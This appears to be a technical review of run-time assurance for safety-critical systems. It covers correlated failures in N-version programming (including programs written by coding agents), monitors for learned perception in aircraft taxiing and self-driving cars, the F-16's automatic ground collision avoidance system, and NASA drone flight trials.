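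Almost all the joint failures occur on hard demands. Even if developers made both channels fail a hundred times less often on easy demands, the channels would still fail together on one demand in 10,000. Testing each channel separately does not reveal this concentration, because two channels that fail at the same rate of 1.1 × 10⁻³ on easy and hard demands would get the same scores.

If developers build the channels by different methods, each has its own difficulty function, and the covariance of the two functions replaces the variance. The covariance could even be negative if what was hard for one channel tended to be easy for the other. Littlewood and Rushby note that engineers typically do not know this covariance and can't easily estimate it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify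 assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical systems require, because joint failures would be so rare that observing enough of them would take as long as testing the whole system.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence is an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. They later defended their findings in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

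Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. Given a set of radar points, the program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers gave each program a different set of 200 test cases to pass, to avoid filtering out shared faults. They then ran all the programs on one million inputs that represented realistic use.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026). This happened 1,255 times, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

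Voting still helped. Groups of three programs failed on 0.00004 of inputs on average, about 18 times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been at most about 0.0000015.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the student programmers had used a casual process with too little testing, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a study of their own in which different programs rarely contained identical faults.

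Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any of the Los Angeles experiments with published failure rates, and that counting identical faults does not test independence. In their own experiment, programs failed on the same inputs because of faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code. One of the critics took part in a later NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

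The critics had no experiment showing that a better process produces independent failures, so the evidence favours Knight and Leveson on this point. Diversity can still work despite their result. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus flight control systems have had massive operational use, apparently without a critical failure where the designers used diverse software. But engineers can't easily derive from that record a number to use for a new system.

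### Programs written by learned models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of these made no errors on a million inputs.

The remaining errors overlapped, with two or more programs failing together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if they had failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometry mistake. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the programming language or the agent did not prevent this. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages,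 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting among three programs reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million and worked well against isolated errors. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. But if two of the three programs share the geometry mistake, they outvote the correct one.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems in five languages. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than they would by chance. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, about 72% did. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, or 27% if all three came from the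 same model. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

Pairs of stronger models shared fewer failures than pairs of weak ones, so better models may reduce the correlation. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed. But as models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may come from hard cases, where the correlation was strongest.

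These experiments gave every programmer the same task, but an override can have a different task from the planner. A planner may need to know whether an object is a cyclist or a pedestrian, while an override only has to detect that something is there. This difference may make their failures less correlated, but some scenes are hard for any system. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of another car throwing a pedestrian under the wheels of a robotaxi, and doubt that any test set would have included it. They add that developers seem to keep finding new rare cases as they collect more of them.

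In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that AI-based checkers be diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. They also see a use for a complex override as a middle layer, as in nuclear plants, which often have a limitation system that keeps the reactor within safe bounds so that the simple shutdown system rarely has to act.

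In the example with easy and hard demands, a complex override reduces the demands that reach the last layer from 1.1 × 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴. If the last layer is a simple guard that is imperfect with probability 10⁻⁴, the bound for the whole system falls from about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸. The guard also makes fewer emergency stops. The bound still depends on the guard being simple and able to detect the hazard.

### The effect of blindness

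Even a perfect monitor responds only to the property its designers chose, such as a roll rate or a measured distance. Littlewood and Rushby stress that this property may be an imperfect sign of the hazard, and a better sign on some demands than on others. Engineers therefore have to measure how well the property detects the hazard as a reliability, and can't cover it with a claim that the monitor is perfect.

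The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose the complex function fails on 10⁻³ of demands, and the override is imperfect with probability 10⁻⁴. Multiplying these gives 10⁻⁷. Now suppose the override also cannot see 1% of hazards, for example because none of its sensors responds to grip. The bound becomes

$$10^{-3} \times (0.01 + 0.99 \times 10^{-4}) \approx 10^{-5}$$

This is a hundred times higher. Making the override flawless would lower it by only about 1%, while reducing the share of invisible hazards from 1% to 0.01% would lower it to about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

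The calculation assumes that the complex function fails no more often on invisible hazards than on visible ones. If both channels use the same camera, it probably does. Suppose it fails on 5% of the invisible hazards, while its overall failure rate is still 10⁻³. The system then fails on at least

$$0.01 \times 0.05 = 5 \times 10^{-4}$$

of demands, so the override prevents at most half of the failures.

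Such failures belong in M₁, the risk formula's term for shared parts. Littlewood and Rushby expect that suitable design can make this term small. That is plausible for an aircraft's fuel system, where engineers can install a second set of gauges, but a second camera would not help a car on black ice if the ice looks like a wet road in both images.

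## Experiments on monitors that depend on learned perception

In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe how a verified guard can fail when it depends on learned perception. A self-driving car chooses its actions using a world model, a description of the road layout and of the people and objects on and around it. Engineers can write a guard that simulates each proposed action in this model and rejects the unsafe ones, and they can verify the guard by traditional methods. But the car has no gauge for the presence of a pedestrian, as it does for its speed, so it builds the world model with learned perception. If the model omits a pedestrian, the guard will accept a plan that would hit her.

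One option is to give the guard its own, simpler model. Automatic emergency braking, for example, uses radar and a few equations for the car's motion, and engineers can verify it for a narrow domain such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph. However, it may brake hard for a cardboard box or cause a rear-end collision. Engineers could add separate emergency systems for other domains, such as city traffic, but the car would then need a selector to choose the right one. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the selector to need machine learning too, although they think its task is simple enough that weaker assurance would suffice.

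Most experiments keep the learned perception and add a monitor that looks for signs that the current output is wrong. The monitor has no true value to compare the output with, so researchers have tried several substitutes, mostly on the task of steering a taxiing aircraft along the centreline using a camera. The safety variable is the *cross-track error*, the aircraft's distance from the centreline. A flight simulator can supply both realistic images and the aircraft's true position, so researchers can count a monitor's mistakes.

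### A second measurement of the aircraft's position

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, presents a demonstration by the aerospace company Collins Aerospace. A neural network estimated the position of the centreline from camera images to guide the steering. The run-time assurance system had to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without stopping it there unnecessarily. Three monitors estimated the cross-track error without using the network:

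- The GPS monitor added up the aircraft's velocity as measured by GPS. This was the preferred estimate.
- The computer vision monitor found the centreline by conventional edge and pattern detection. It served when GPS was unavailable or less accurate, and its estimate also corrected the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor added up measured accelerations. It served when the other two were unavailable.

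Adding up measurements accumulates their errors. For example, a constant velocity error of 0.05 m/s puts the position estimate off by 3 m after a minute, and a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² puts it off by 18 m. The inertial monitor can therefore cover only a short gap.

A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence, and a second component commanded the aircraft to fly at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, and the system used that result to let the aircraft recover from a temporary slowdown or halt.

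The team deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no counts of missed detections or false alarms, so the demonstration shows that the mechanism works against a known defect but not how often it would fail.

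Cofer also asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They can for this task, because the runway's location is fixed and recorded in a database, GPS provides a position that does not depend on the camera, and the backup only has to slow down or stop. A car can also use GPS and a map to check its lane, but the map does not show where pedestrians are.

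### Patterns inside the network

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied a guard that needs no second sensor. It works on TaxiNet, the network in an experimental taxiing system from Boeing, which estimates the cross-track error and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft and the centreline). They built the guard in three steps:

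1. They ran the network on 5,554 images with known positions and marked every image for which the estimate was wrong by more than 1 m or 5°.
2. A program searched the values of the network's internal neurons for combinations that occurred only with marked images. One such rule had eight conditions. It applied to 755 images, and the network was wrong on all of them.
3. They kept the rules that applied to many images.

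In operation, the guard rejects an image if the neuron values match any of these rules. The system then takes another image, and aborts or enters a fail-safe state after too many rejections in a row.

On a different set of 11,108 images, the guard rejected 17.9%. Excluding these images reduced the average position error from 1.19 m to 1.07 m and the average heading error from 7.9° to 6.4°. The heading error still exceeded the 5° threshold that the researchers had used to define a mistake when they built the guard.

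For their analysis, Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted headings into three classes: left, straight and right. Their published counts show how the guard handled correct and wrong classes:

| Network's heading class | Images | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7,775 | 840 (11%) | 6,935 (89%) |
| Wrong | 3,333 | 1,143 (34%) | 2,190 (66%) |

The guard therefore missed two thirds of the wrong classes. Not all of the 840 other rejections were false alarms, because an estimate can be in the correct class but more than 5° off, or the position estimate can be wrong.

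To find the effect on the whole system, the researchers replaced the camera and network with a table of error probabilities. A model checker, a program that calculates how likely a system is to reach a given state, then worked out the probability of leaving the taxiway. The calculation for three successive steering decisions is short enough to do by hand. The aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight. Almost all the risk comes from one sequence of errors:

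| Situation | Wrong decision | Probability without guard | Probability with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the centreline, heading straight | turn right | 26.6% | 23.7% |
| Right of the centreline, heading right | continue | 19.9% | 14.9% |
| Further right, heading right | continue | 17.2% | 11.1% |
| All three in a row | leave the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |

A guard that misses most errors can still halve the risk here, because the aircraft leaves the taxiway only after three errors in a row and the guard makes each error less likely. But even a 0.4% chance of leaving the taxiway within three decisions is far too high for an aircraft in service.

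The calculation also treats each image as independent of the others. Ten rejections in a row would then have a probability of about 3 in 100 million, so the system would almost never abort. But images taken moments apart show nearly the same scene. If low sun spoils one, it will probably spoil the next, so rejections and errors would both tend to come in runs. The real system would then abort more often than the model predicts, and could also leave the taxiway more often. Păsăreanu and colleagues do state that they assume a fixed mix of images and a representative data set.

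Pasareanu (2024), in *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describes a related approach. Researchers start from the safety requirement and derive conditions on the network's behaviour that would keep the aircraft safe. A monitor then checks the network's outputs against these conditions.

A monitor can also switch between networks. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) compares two networks for the taxiing task. One is good overall but slightly biased on one side of the centreline. The other is better on that side but has large errors far out on the opposite side. The monitor activates whichever network does better in the current situation, or a conventional fallback if neither is good enough.

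Choosing the better network is difficult because the choice depends on where the aircraft is, which both networks are supposed to estimate. He and Schumann point out that the monitor's signals cannot contain the true values. The monitor also receives data from the navigation system, so its choice can be better than the networks' own estimates only to the extent that those data are better.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

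Neural networks often fail on inputs unlike their training data. *Out-of-distribution detection* scores each input by how much it differs from those data. One common method trains a second network to compress and reconstruct the training images. If this network reconstructs a new image badly, the image is probably unlike the training images.

The score measures how unusual an input is, and engineers use it as a stand-in for error. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 works on monitoring in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. They explain that engineers watch for changes in the data because the correct answers are often unavailable during operation. They also describe a change that this can miss, in which the relationship between inputs and correct answers shifts. For example, an airport might move a taxiway's centreline and leave the old one visible. The images would look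 familiar, but a network that followed the old line would be wrong.

Unusual images can also be harmless. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) tested a TaxiNet controller in the X-Plane flight simulator at different times of day and under clear and overcast skies. The clouds clearly changed the camera images but hardly affected the steering, because the controller first reduces each image to a coarse version in which the two skies look much alike. A detector that compared the full images could have raised a false alarm.

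From one starting position, the aircraft left the runway in the morning but taxied safely at night. In the morning, the network mistook a stripe at the side of the runway for the centreline, and at night the stripe was too dark to detect. From another position, the aircraft taxied safely in the morning but left the runway at night, because the network could not detect the centreline in the dark. An alarm that responded to darkness would have caught the second failure, but it would have missed the first and sounded during the safe night run.

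Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, offer a way to use such a score without assuming that it tracks error well. They trained a taxiing network on images from clear mornings. In 20 simulated runs, rain began after 20 s, the network's estimates deteriorated immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway every time. Their system adds an alarm based on an unfamiliarity score and a fallback that brakes. The fallback uses only the aircraft's measured speed, so it still works when the camera is useless.

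They set the alarm's threshold from recorded runs in which they know the true position. For each run with a fault, they note the score at the first moment when the position estimate is too far off. Suppose they have 99 scores and set the threshold at the lowest. If a new fault comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. The monitor misses the fault only if its score is the lowest, which has a probability of 1 in 100.

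In general, the probability of missing a fault that occurs is at most

$$r + \frac{1}{n+1} + d$$

Here n is the number of recorded faults, and r is the extra risk that engineers accept to get fewer false alarms. d measures how much the faults in operation differ from the recorded ones, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as δ in Wan and colleagues' inequality.

The bound holds even if the score is useless, but such a score would cause many false alarms. In the taxiing simulations, Sinha and colleagues report few false alarms, and calibration took orders of magnitude fewer samples than training the network did. The method is therefore practical for an operator who wants to use an existing system at a new airport and can make some trial runs there.

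But the bound cannot support very strong claims. To show that the monitor misses no more than one fault in a million, engineers would need at least a million recorded faults. The term d is a bigger problem. If one fault in five in service comes from low sun, and the trial runs included no low sun, d is at least 0.2 and the bound rises by at least 20 percentage points. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can bound d tightly without further assumptions.

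Their drone experiments test the backup. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road, and if its vision failed it could only land. Their planner kept a landing place within reach at all times, first on one side of the road and then on the other. A planner that looked for a landing place only after the failure landed on the road. The drone had a perfect alarm in these tests, so the results show the value of planning ahead but not how well failures can be detected.

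A network can also estimate its own uncertainty. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway from camera images. On a set of runway images, it was more accurate than the comparison networks, and its uncertainty estimates matched its errors well. The paper proposes using these uncertainty estimates to detect faults during landing. Like Sinha's threshold, they can become unreliable when conditions differ from those in the calibration images.

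### Predicting the failure instead of the error

A position error of one metre hardly matters in the middle of the runway but can be serious at the edge. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore trained their detector to predict whether the aircraft would leave the runway, regardless of how large the network's error was. They used the simulator to produce camera images for chosen combinations of position, heading, time of day and cloud conditions. They then calculated whether the controller would steer the aircraft off the runway within 10 s of each starting point, and labelled the image with the result.

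Simulating a million runs one by one would have taken about 70 days. Learned reachability took about 15 hours for one runway but may have mislabelled some images.

The aircraft slows down whenever the detector raises an alarm. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) describes an early version of this method, which reduced the share of starting states from which the aircraft left the runway from 25.75% to 18.24% in one test case. Chakraborty and colleagues later reduced it to 14.83%. In some of the remaining failures, the aircraft starts so close to the edge, pointing outwards, that it cannot turn in time even if the detector raises an alarm.

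They also set the threshold so that the alarm should catch a chosen share of failures, say 95%, in conditions like those in the calibration images. But the detector predicted failures poorly on a runway with yellow lines, which the training images did not include.

### A lidar check without machine learning

All these monitors except the GPS and inertial ones rely on camera images. Perception Simplex avoids both cameras and learning for the narrow task of detecting whether there is an obstacle ahead. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends this earlier design.

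The learned system drives the car. Meanwhile, a separate program groups lidar points into objects using only their geometry. Because the program follows fixed rules, engineers can work out which obstacles it must detect. An obstacle of height y at distance x is certain to be detected if

$$y \geq kx + b$$

where k and b depend on the lidar and the program's settings. Taller obstacles are thus certain to appear from further away. If the program finds an obstacle in the car's way that the learned system has missed, the car brakes to a stop.

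The formula also gives a speed limit. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 m. The program must then detect an obstacle 0.8 m tall from 60 m away. If the car takes 0.5 s to react and brakes at 5 m/s², it can stop within that distance from about 22 m/s. The program is only guaranteed to detect an obstacle 0.4 m tall within 20 m, which limits the car to about 12 m/s. On ice, where the car can brake at only 1.5 m/s², the limit for the taller obstacle falls to about 13 m/s. The designer has to decide in advance how small an obstacle the car must avoid.

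The guarantee covers only one kind of perception fault, the failure to notice that an obstacle exists. It does not cover mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian or misjudging the lane. It also assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles do not move. Bansal and colleagues consider it applicable to highways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic, because an obstacle moving away only gives the car more room, but they leave crossing traffic as an open problem. Since the only response is a full stop, a car on the highway could still be hit by a truck behind it.

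### Letting the check use the network's lane lines

Perception Simplex also causes many unnecessary stops, because it lacks lane information and may brake for an object beside the road. Synergistic Simplex reduces these stops by letting the learned and verified parts send information to each other.

In one approach, when the planner misses an obstacle, the verified part reports it to the planner and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the safety check and stops otherwise. This does not weaken the guarantee, because the verified part checks every plan the planner produces.

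The verified part, in turn, uses lane lines from the learned system. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for obstacles in neighbouring lanes, and ignores objects further away. This dependence is riskier because a wrong lane line could make an obstacle ahead appear to be in the next lane.

Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if the lane detector and the learned obstacle detector are *independent*, meaning that neither uses the other's output, directly or indirectly. The guarantee covers cases where the obstacle detector fails and the lane detector works. They also prove that the verified part must not use anything the learned obstacle detector depends on, such as a shared preprocessing step, because a single fault there could make both fail.

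If the lane detector and the obstacle detector fail together, Synergistic Simplex is worse than Perception Simplex. If each fault has a 50% chance of spreading along each connection in the software, the probability that a fault reaches the planner is 75% without a safety layer, 50% with Perception Simplex and 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues argue that neither design guarantees safety in this case, since a car with faulty lane detection may drift into oncoming traffic with either design.

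That is true of the formal guarantee, but how much safety the car loses depends on how often the two faults happen together. The proof defines independence by how information flows through the software. Two detectors can meet that definition and still fail together in hard scenes, as separately written programs do. In the experiments, one network, TransFuser++, produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data.

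The researchers tested the lane-line version in CARLA, a driving simulator, with parked obstacles. To create a fault, they recorded the learned system's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each design drove ten times in each situation:

| | Learned system alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex (lane lines only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
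| Obstacle in the car's lane: routes completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |

Perception Simplex prevented every collision but stopped unnecessarily in nine of the ten runs with the obstacle in the next lane. Using the lane lines reduced this to three. Safe driving also took longer, about 15 s per completed route instead of 10.5 s.

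TransFuser++ cannot accept new constraints, so the researchers tested the replanning link separately in another simulator, nuPlan. The car got past the obstacle and completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the point where the safety layer would brake. No experiment combined both links in one car.

### What a test with chosen faults can measure

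In most of these experiments the researchers chose the faults, such as missing afternoon images, sudden rain or replayed commands. They had good reasons, since natural faults may be too rare to study and a simulator supplies the true position, which a monitor in service lacks. Such tests can show whether an alarm leads to braking in time, how many unnecessary stops it causes, and whether one design handles the same fault better than another.

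Tests with injected faults can't show how often a fault occurs on real roads or what else goes wrong when it does. Bansal and colleagues, for example, replayed commands from an empty road to make the learned system miss an obstacle while the lidar worked perfectly. They ran these tests in daylight, in clear weather and without traffic. In heavy snow, the learned system may miss an obstacle just when the lidar check loses it among reflections.

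A large set of samples can also seem broader than it is. Chakraborty and colleagues used about a million samples to compute the unsafe states for a runway, but the samples covered only six combinations of time of day and cloud. More samples of the same kind would make the results for that runway more precise but would add no information about yellow lines.

Two monitors can behave identically in every tested scene and differently everywhere else, so test results alone cannot bound the errors in untested conditions. Engineers need an additional argument. They can assume that future scenes will follow the same distribution as the tested ones, as the calibrated alarms require, but a new airport or a change of season can violate that assumption. Or they can find a physical reason that covers untested cases. The lidar formula, for example, applies to every stationary obstacle that is tall enough,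 including kinds no developer has thought of, but only while the lidar works as the formula assumes.

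## Flight trials and service records of complete systems

Pilots and test teams have also flown complete run-time assurance systems, and these flights can expose the systems to faults that no researcher chose. The clearest success is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

### The F-16's last-moment pull-up

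Auto GCAS uses navigation data to locate the aircraft on a stored digital map of terrain heights. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began at once, and compares that path with the terrain ahead plus a safety margin. The pilot keeps control until the path is about to enter the margin, at which point the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Auto GCAS is designed to act late because fighter pilots fly low and dive towards the ground as part of their work, and a system that intervened early would keep interrupting them. An alert pilot will usually have pulled up before the system acts.

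A simplified calculation shows how much height the recovery needs. Suppose an F-16 dives at 45° and a constant 250 m/s (about 490 knots), and takes one second to roll level. It loses about 177 m during the roll. In the 5 g pull-up, gravity cancels at most 1 g, so the flight path curves upwards at 4 g or more and the aircraft loses at most a further

$$\frac{250^2}{4 \times 9.8} \times (1 - \cos 45°) \approx 467\ \text{m}$$

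The recovery must therefore begin about 640 m above the terrain, plus the safety margin.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness over Arizona in May 2016, during a turn at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Cockpit voice warnings sounded, first for altitude and then to pull up, and his instructor called "two recover" three times over the radio. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took control. It levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, a distance the aircraft would have fallen in little more than three seconds had the dive continued.

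Both conditions of the safety argument hold unusually well here. The safety variables are the aircraft's position, its motion and the height of the terrain. Terrain does not move, so surveyors can map it years in advance, and the aircraft already measures its own motion. The monitor doesn't need to detect whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted, because the same pull-up is right in each case. Designers can also add a margin for errors of known size. Over a 45° slope, for example, a position error of 50 m makes the expected terrain height wrong by 50 m.

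The backup is one short manoeuvre into air that is usually empty, so it needs no route, landing site or prediction of what anyone else will do.

### What a count of saves leaves out

An early count in Air & Space Forces Magazine put the number of pilots saved at four. The 2016 case is strong evidence that the system saved the pilot, because he was unconscious and could not have pulled up. When the pilot is awake, investigators have to judge whether he would have reacted in time, but the system triggers so late that there is little doubt if the map and position were correct.

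Four saves alone do not give a success rate, which also depends on how many F-16s with a working system hit the ground in the same period. The rate is 100% if none did and 50% if four did. The count also omits needless pull-ups, which pilots may not report if they caused no harm, and near misses in which the pilot recovered just before the system would have acted. Comparing ground collisions per flight hour before and after installation would be more informative, if pilots flew similar missions in both periods.

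According to the same magazine article, the squadron that had flight-tested Auto GCAS was still testing fixes for problems found in the field, so service experience helped to improve the system as well as evaluate it.

Several operators are extending their use of the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). The U.S. Air Force is still expanding and upgrading it, according to its article *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). The U.S. Navy will begin installing it on Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Israel's defence ministry has contracted to fit its F-16s with a system that takes over before a crash even if the pilot is unconscious, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*. These decisions show confidence in the approach but do not measure its failure rate.

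Before the ground collision system entered service, the US Air Force estimated that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground caused 75% of F-16 fatalities and 26% of aircraft losses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. About three quarters of the aircraft losses would therefore still have happened even with a perfect system.

Cohen (2024), *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*, reports that an investigation found the F-16C crashed after partially losing power. This finding does not establish whether Auto GCAS was working or could have helped. In general, though, a power failure can cut off the navigation data a monitor needs and the controls a backup needs, so one fault can disable both.

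Low speed also limits recovery. Lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft that can pull at most 5 g at 200 m/s can pull only 1.25 g at 100 m/s. An aircraft that starts to fall when it is slow and close to the ground may already be outside the recoverable set, even if the monitor has its exact position.

### NASA's drone flights

A drone flying over a city must avoid other hazards besides the ground, and no single manoeuvre deals with all of them. In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues describe 115 flights at NASA's Langley Research Center, most of them with a modified eight-rotor drone. An unverified commercial autopilot flew the drone, while separate computers monitored hazards and could order the autopilot to change its flight mode.

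In the first 61 flights, between August 2021 and July 2022, the monitoring system only recorded what it would have done. In the next 54, up to October 2023, it could act. The main hazards and responses were:

| Hazard | What triggers a response | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle nearby | a building or tree on the stored map is less than 50 feet (15 m) away | hover |
| Low battery | less than 200 s of estimated flying time remains | land immediately |
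| Pilot's radio link lost | the control signal falls below its minimum | fly to an assigned landing point |
| Poor satellite navigation | satellite count or position uncertainty reaches its failure level (6 satellites, 10 m) | land immediately |
| Drone near the edge of its permitted area | after a total power failure, it would fall across the boundary | land immediately |
| Possible loss of control | the combined risk from autopilot, motors, wind and people below is too high | fly to an assigned landing point or land immediately |

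If several hazards occurred together, an immediate landing took priority over flying to the assigned point, which took priority over hovering. Another program checked whether the autopilot could carry out the order. Hovering required working position and velocity data, and flying to a landing point also required valid coordinates. The program allowed an immediate landing from any state.

On one flight, the drone entered a narrow corridor between two buildings, above a dense crowd. One part of the system recommended hovering because of the buildings, and another recommended landing immediately because of the risk to the people below. The system selected landing, as its designers intended. The drone began to descend, and the pilot took over within seconds.

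The buildings and the crowd were simulated. On a real street, a controlled descent might be better than an uncontrolled fall, but the drone could still have come down among the people it was meant to protect. The flights were a much more thorough test of whether the system selected the intended response than of whether that response was safe, because Ancel and colleagues did not set out to test how the autopilot performed after a mode change.

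Two events in another flight involved real equipment. The autopilot detected a weak telemetry signal from the ground station and started its own return manoeuvre before the monitoring system reacted to a nearby virtual building. The monitoring system checked the pilot's radio link, which was separate from this telemetry link. The pilot stopped the drone and waited about a minute for the signal to recover. Later, the monitoring system detected a low battery and called for an immediate landing, but the pilot flew the drone back towards the launch point and landed it there.

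### Missing backups and virtual buildings

The drones had no independent backup, because every response was a mode of the same unverified autopilot. If the autopilot stopped responding, the monitoring system could detect the missing signal, but its order to land would go to the autopilot that had just failed. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full run-time assurance system would need a separate, highly assured controller for such failures.

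They also state that the virtual obstacles gave good verification results but "did not achieve full validation". Validation means checking whether the requirements themselves meet the real need. Tests with virtual buildings can show whether the drone reacts at 50 feet, but virtual buildings don't block satellite signals or create gusts.

The 50-foot limit may therefore fail to prevent a collision. Suppose the drone approaches a wall at 5 m/s with a position error of almost 10 m, just below the failure level. When the system calculates a distance of 15 m, the real distance may be little more than 5 m. The drone could travel 2.5 m before the next half-second check and another 4.2 m while braking at 3 m/s², so it would need 6.7 m to stop and would hit the wall. Buildings block and reflect satellite signals, which makes such errors more likely and the monitor less reliable near the walls the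 drone must avoid.

The flights showed that the system worked in real time on the drone's computers. It produced results at least once a second without significant delays, and the autopilot nearly always responded almost immediately. But even if all 54 flights with active intervention had gone perfectly and future flights were exactly like them, engineers could claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 5.4% of flights would fail. The team also chose routes that would trigger the monitors, so the number of interventions is a poor guide to how often a delivery drone would need one.

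### Assurance efficacy

Engineers need some way to decide whether a safeguard like this is worth the work of verifying it. Neogi, Young and Dill, in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, propose a measure called *assurance efficacy*. It is the reduction in a hazard's operational risk that a given response achieves within a given monitoring system:

$$\text{assurance efficacy} = \text{risk without the response} - \text{risk with the response}$$

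The definition includes the monitoring system because a good landing manoeuvre achieves little if the monitor triggers it too late, and can do harm if triggered needlessly. The definition also covers the cost, time and uncertainty of verification. One simple response to one hazard may therefore be better than several responses with complicated rules for choosing among them.

Neogi and colleagues apply the idea to a small drone that can return to base, land at a prepared or unprepared site, end the flight immediately, or hold its position. Neither returning to base nor landing immediately is better in general. Returning may work well after the radio link fails, but it is dangerous if the battery is nearly empty. Landing immediately avoids that danger but may put people on the ground at risk.

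Adding up the risks can also mislead. A response that reduces one hazard from deadly to serious may prevent deaths, so it can be better than one that makes a larger total reduction across two hazards. Some responses cannot be ranked, for instance if one makes an accident less likely and the other makes it less severe. Neogi and colleagues therefore warn against attaching precise numbers to systems that are still being designed.

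Even with this measure, the response must be verified. Neogi and colleagues require both the monitor and the response to meet the assurance level of the function they protect. The drone system in the NASA flights did not meet this requirement because its responses relied on the commercial autopilot.

To test the decision software, the team identified 472 relevant failure cases from more than 90,000 possible test cases. Removing duplicates left 92. They ran all 92 using flight logs and a simulator, corrected the design errors they found, and ran the cases again. This is good evidence that the software follows its decision table, but a wrong entry in the table could pass every test.

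### An air taxi that has to keep flying

A small drone can often land at once, but an air taxi with passengers may have nowhere to land. Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) worked through this case for NASA in *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*. They designed, on paper, a control system for an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically and carries a pilot and four passengers. The complex function is an automatic landing program. The backup brings the aircraft to a hover within two seconds, and a highly trained pilot then takes over.

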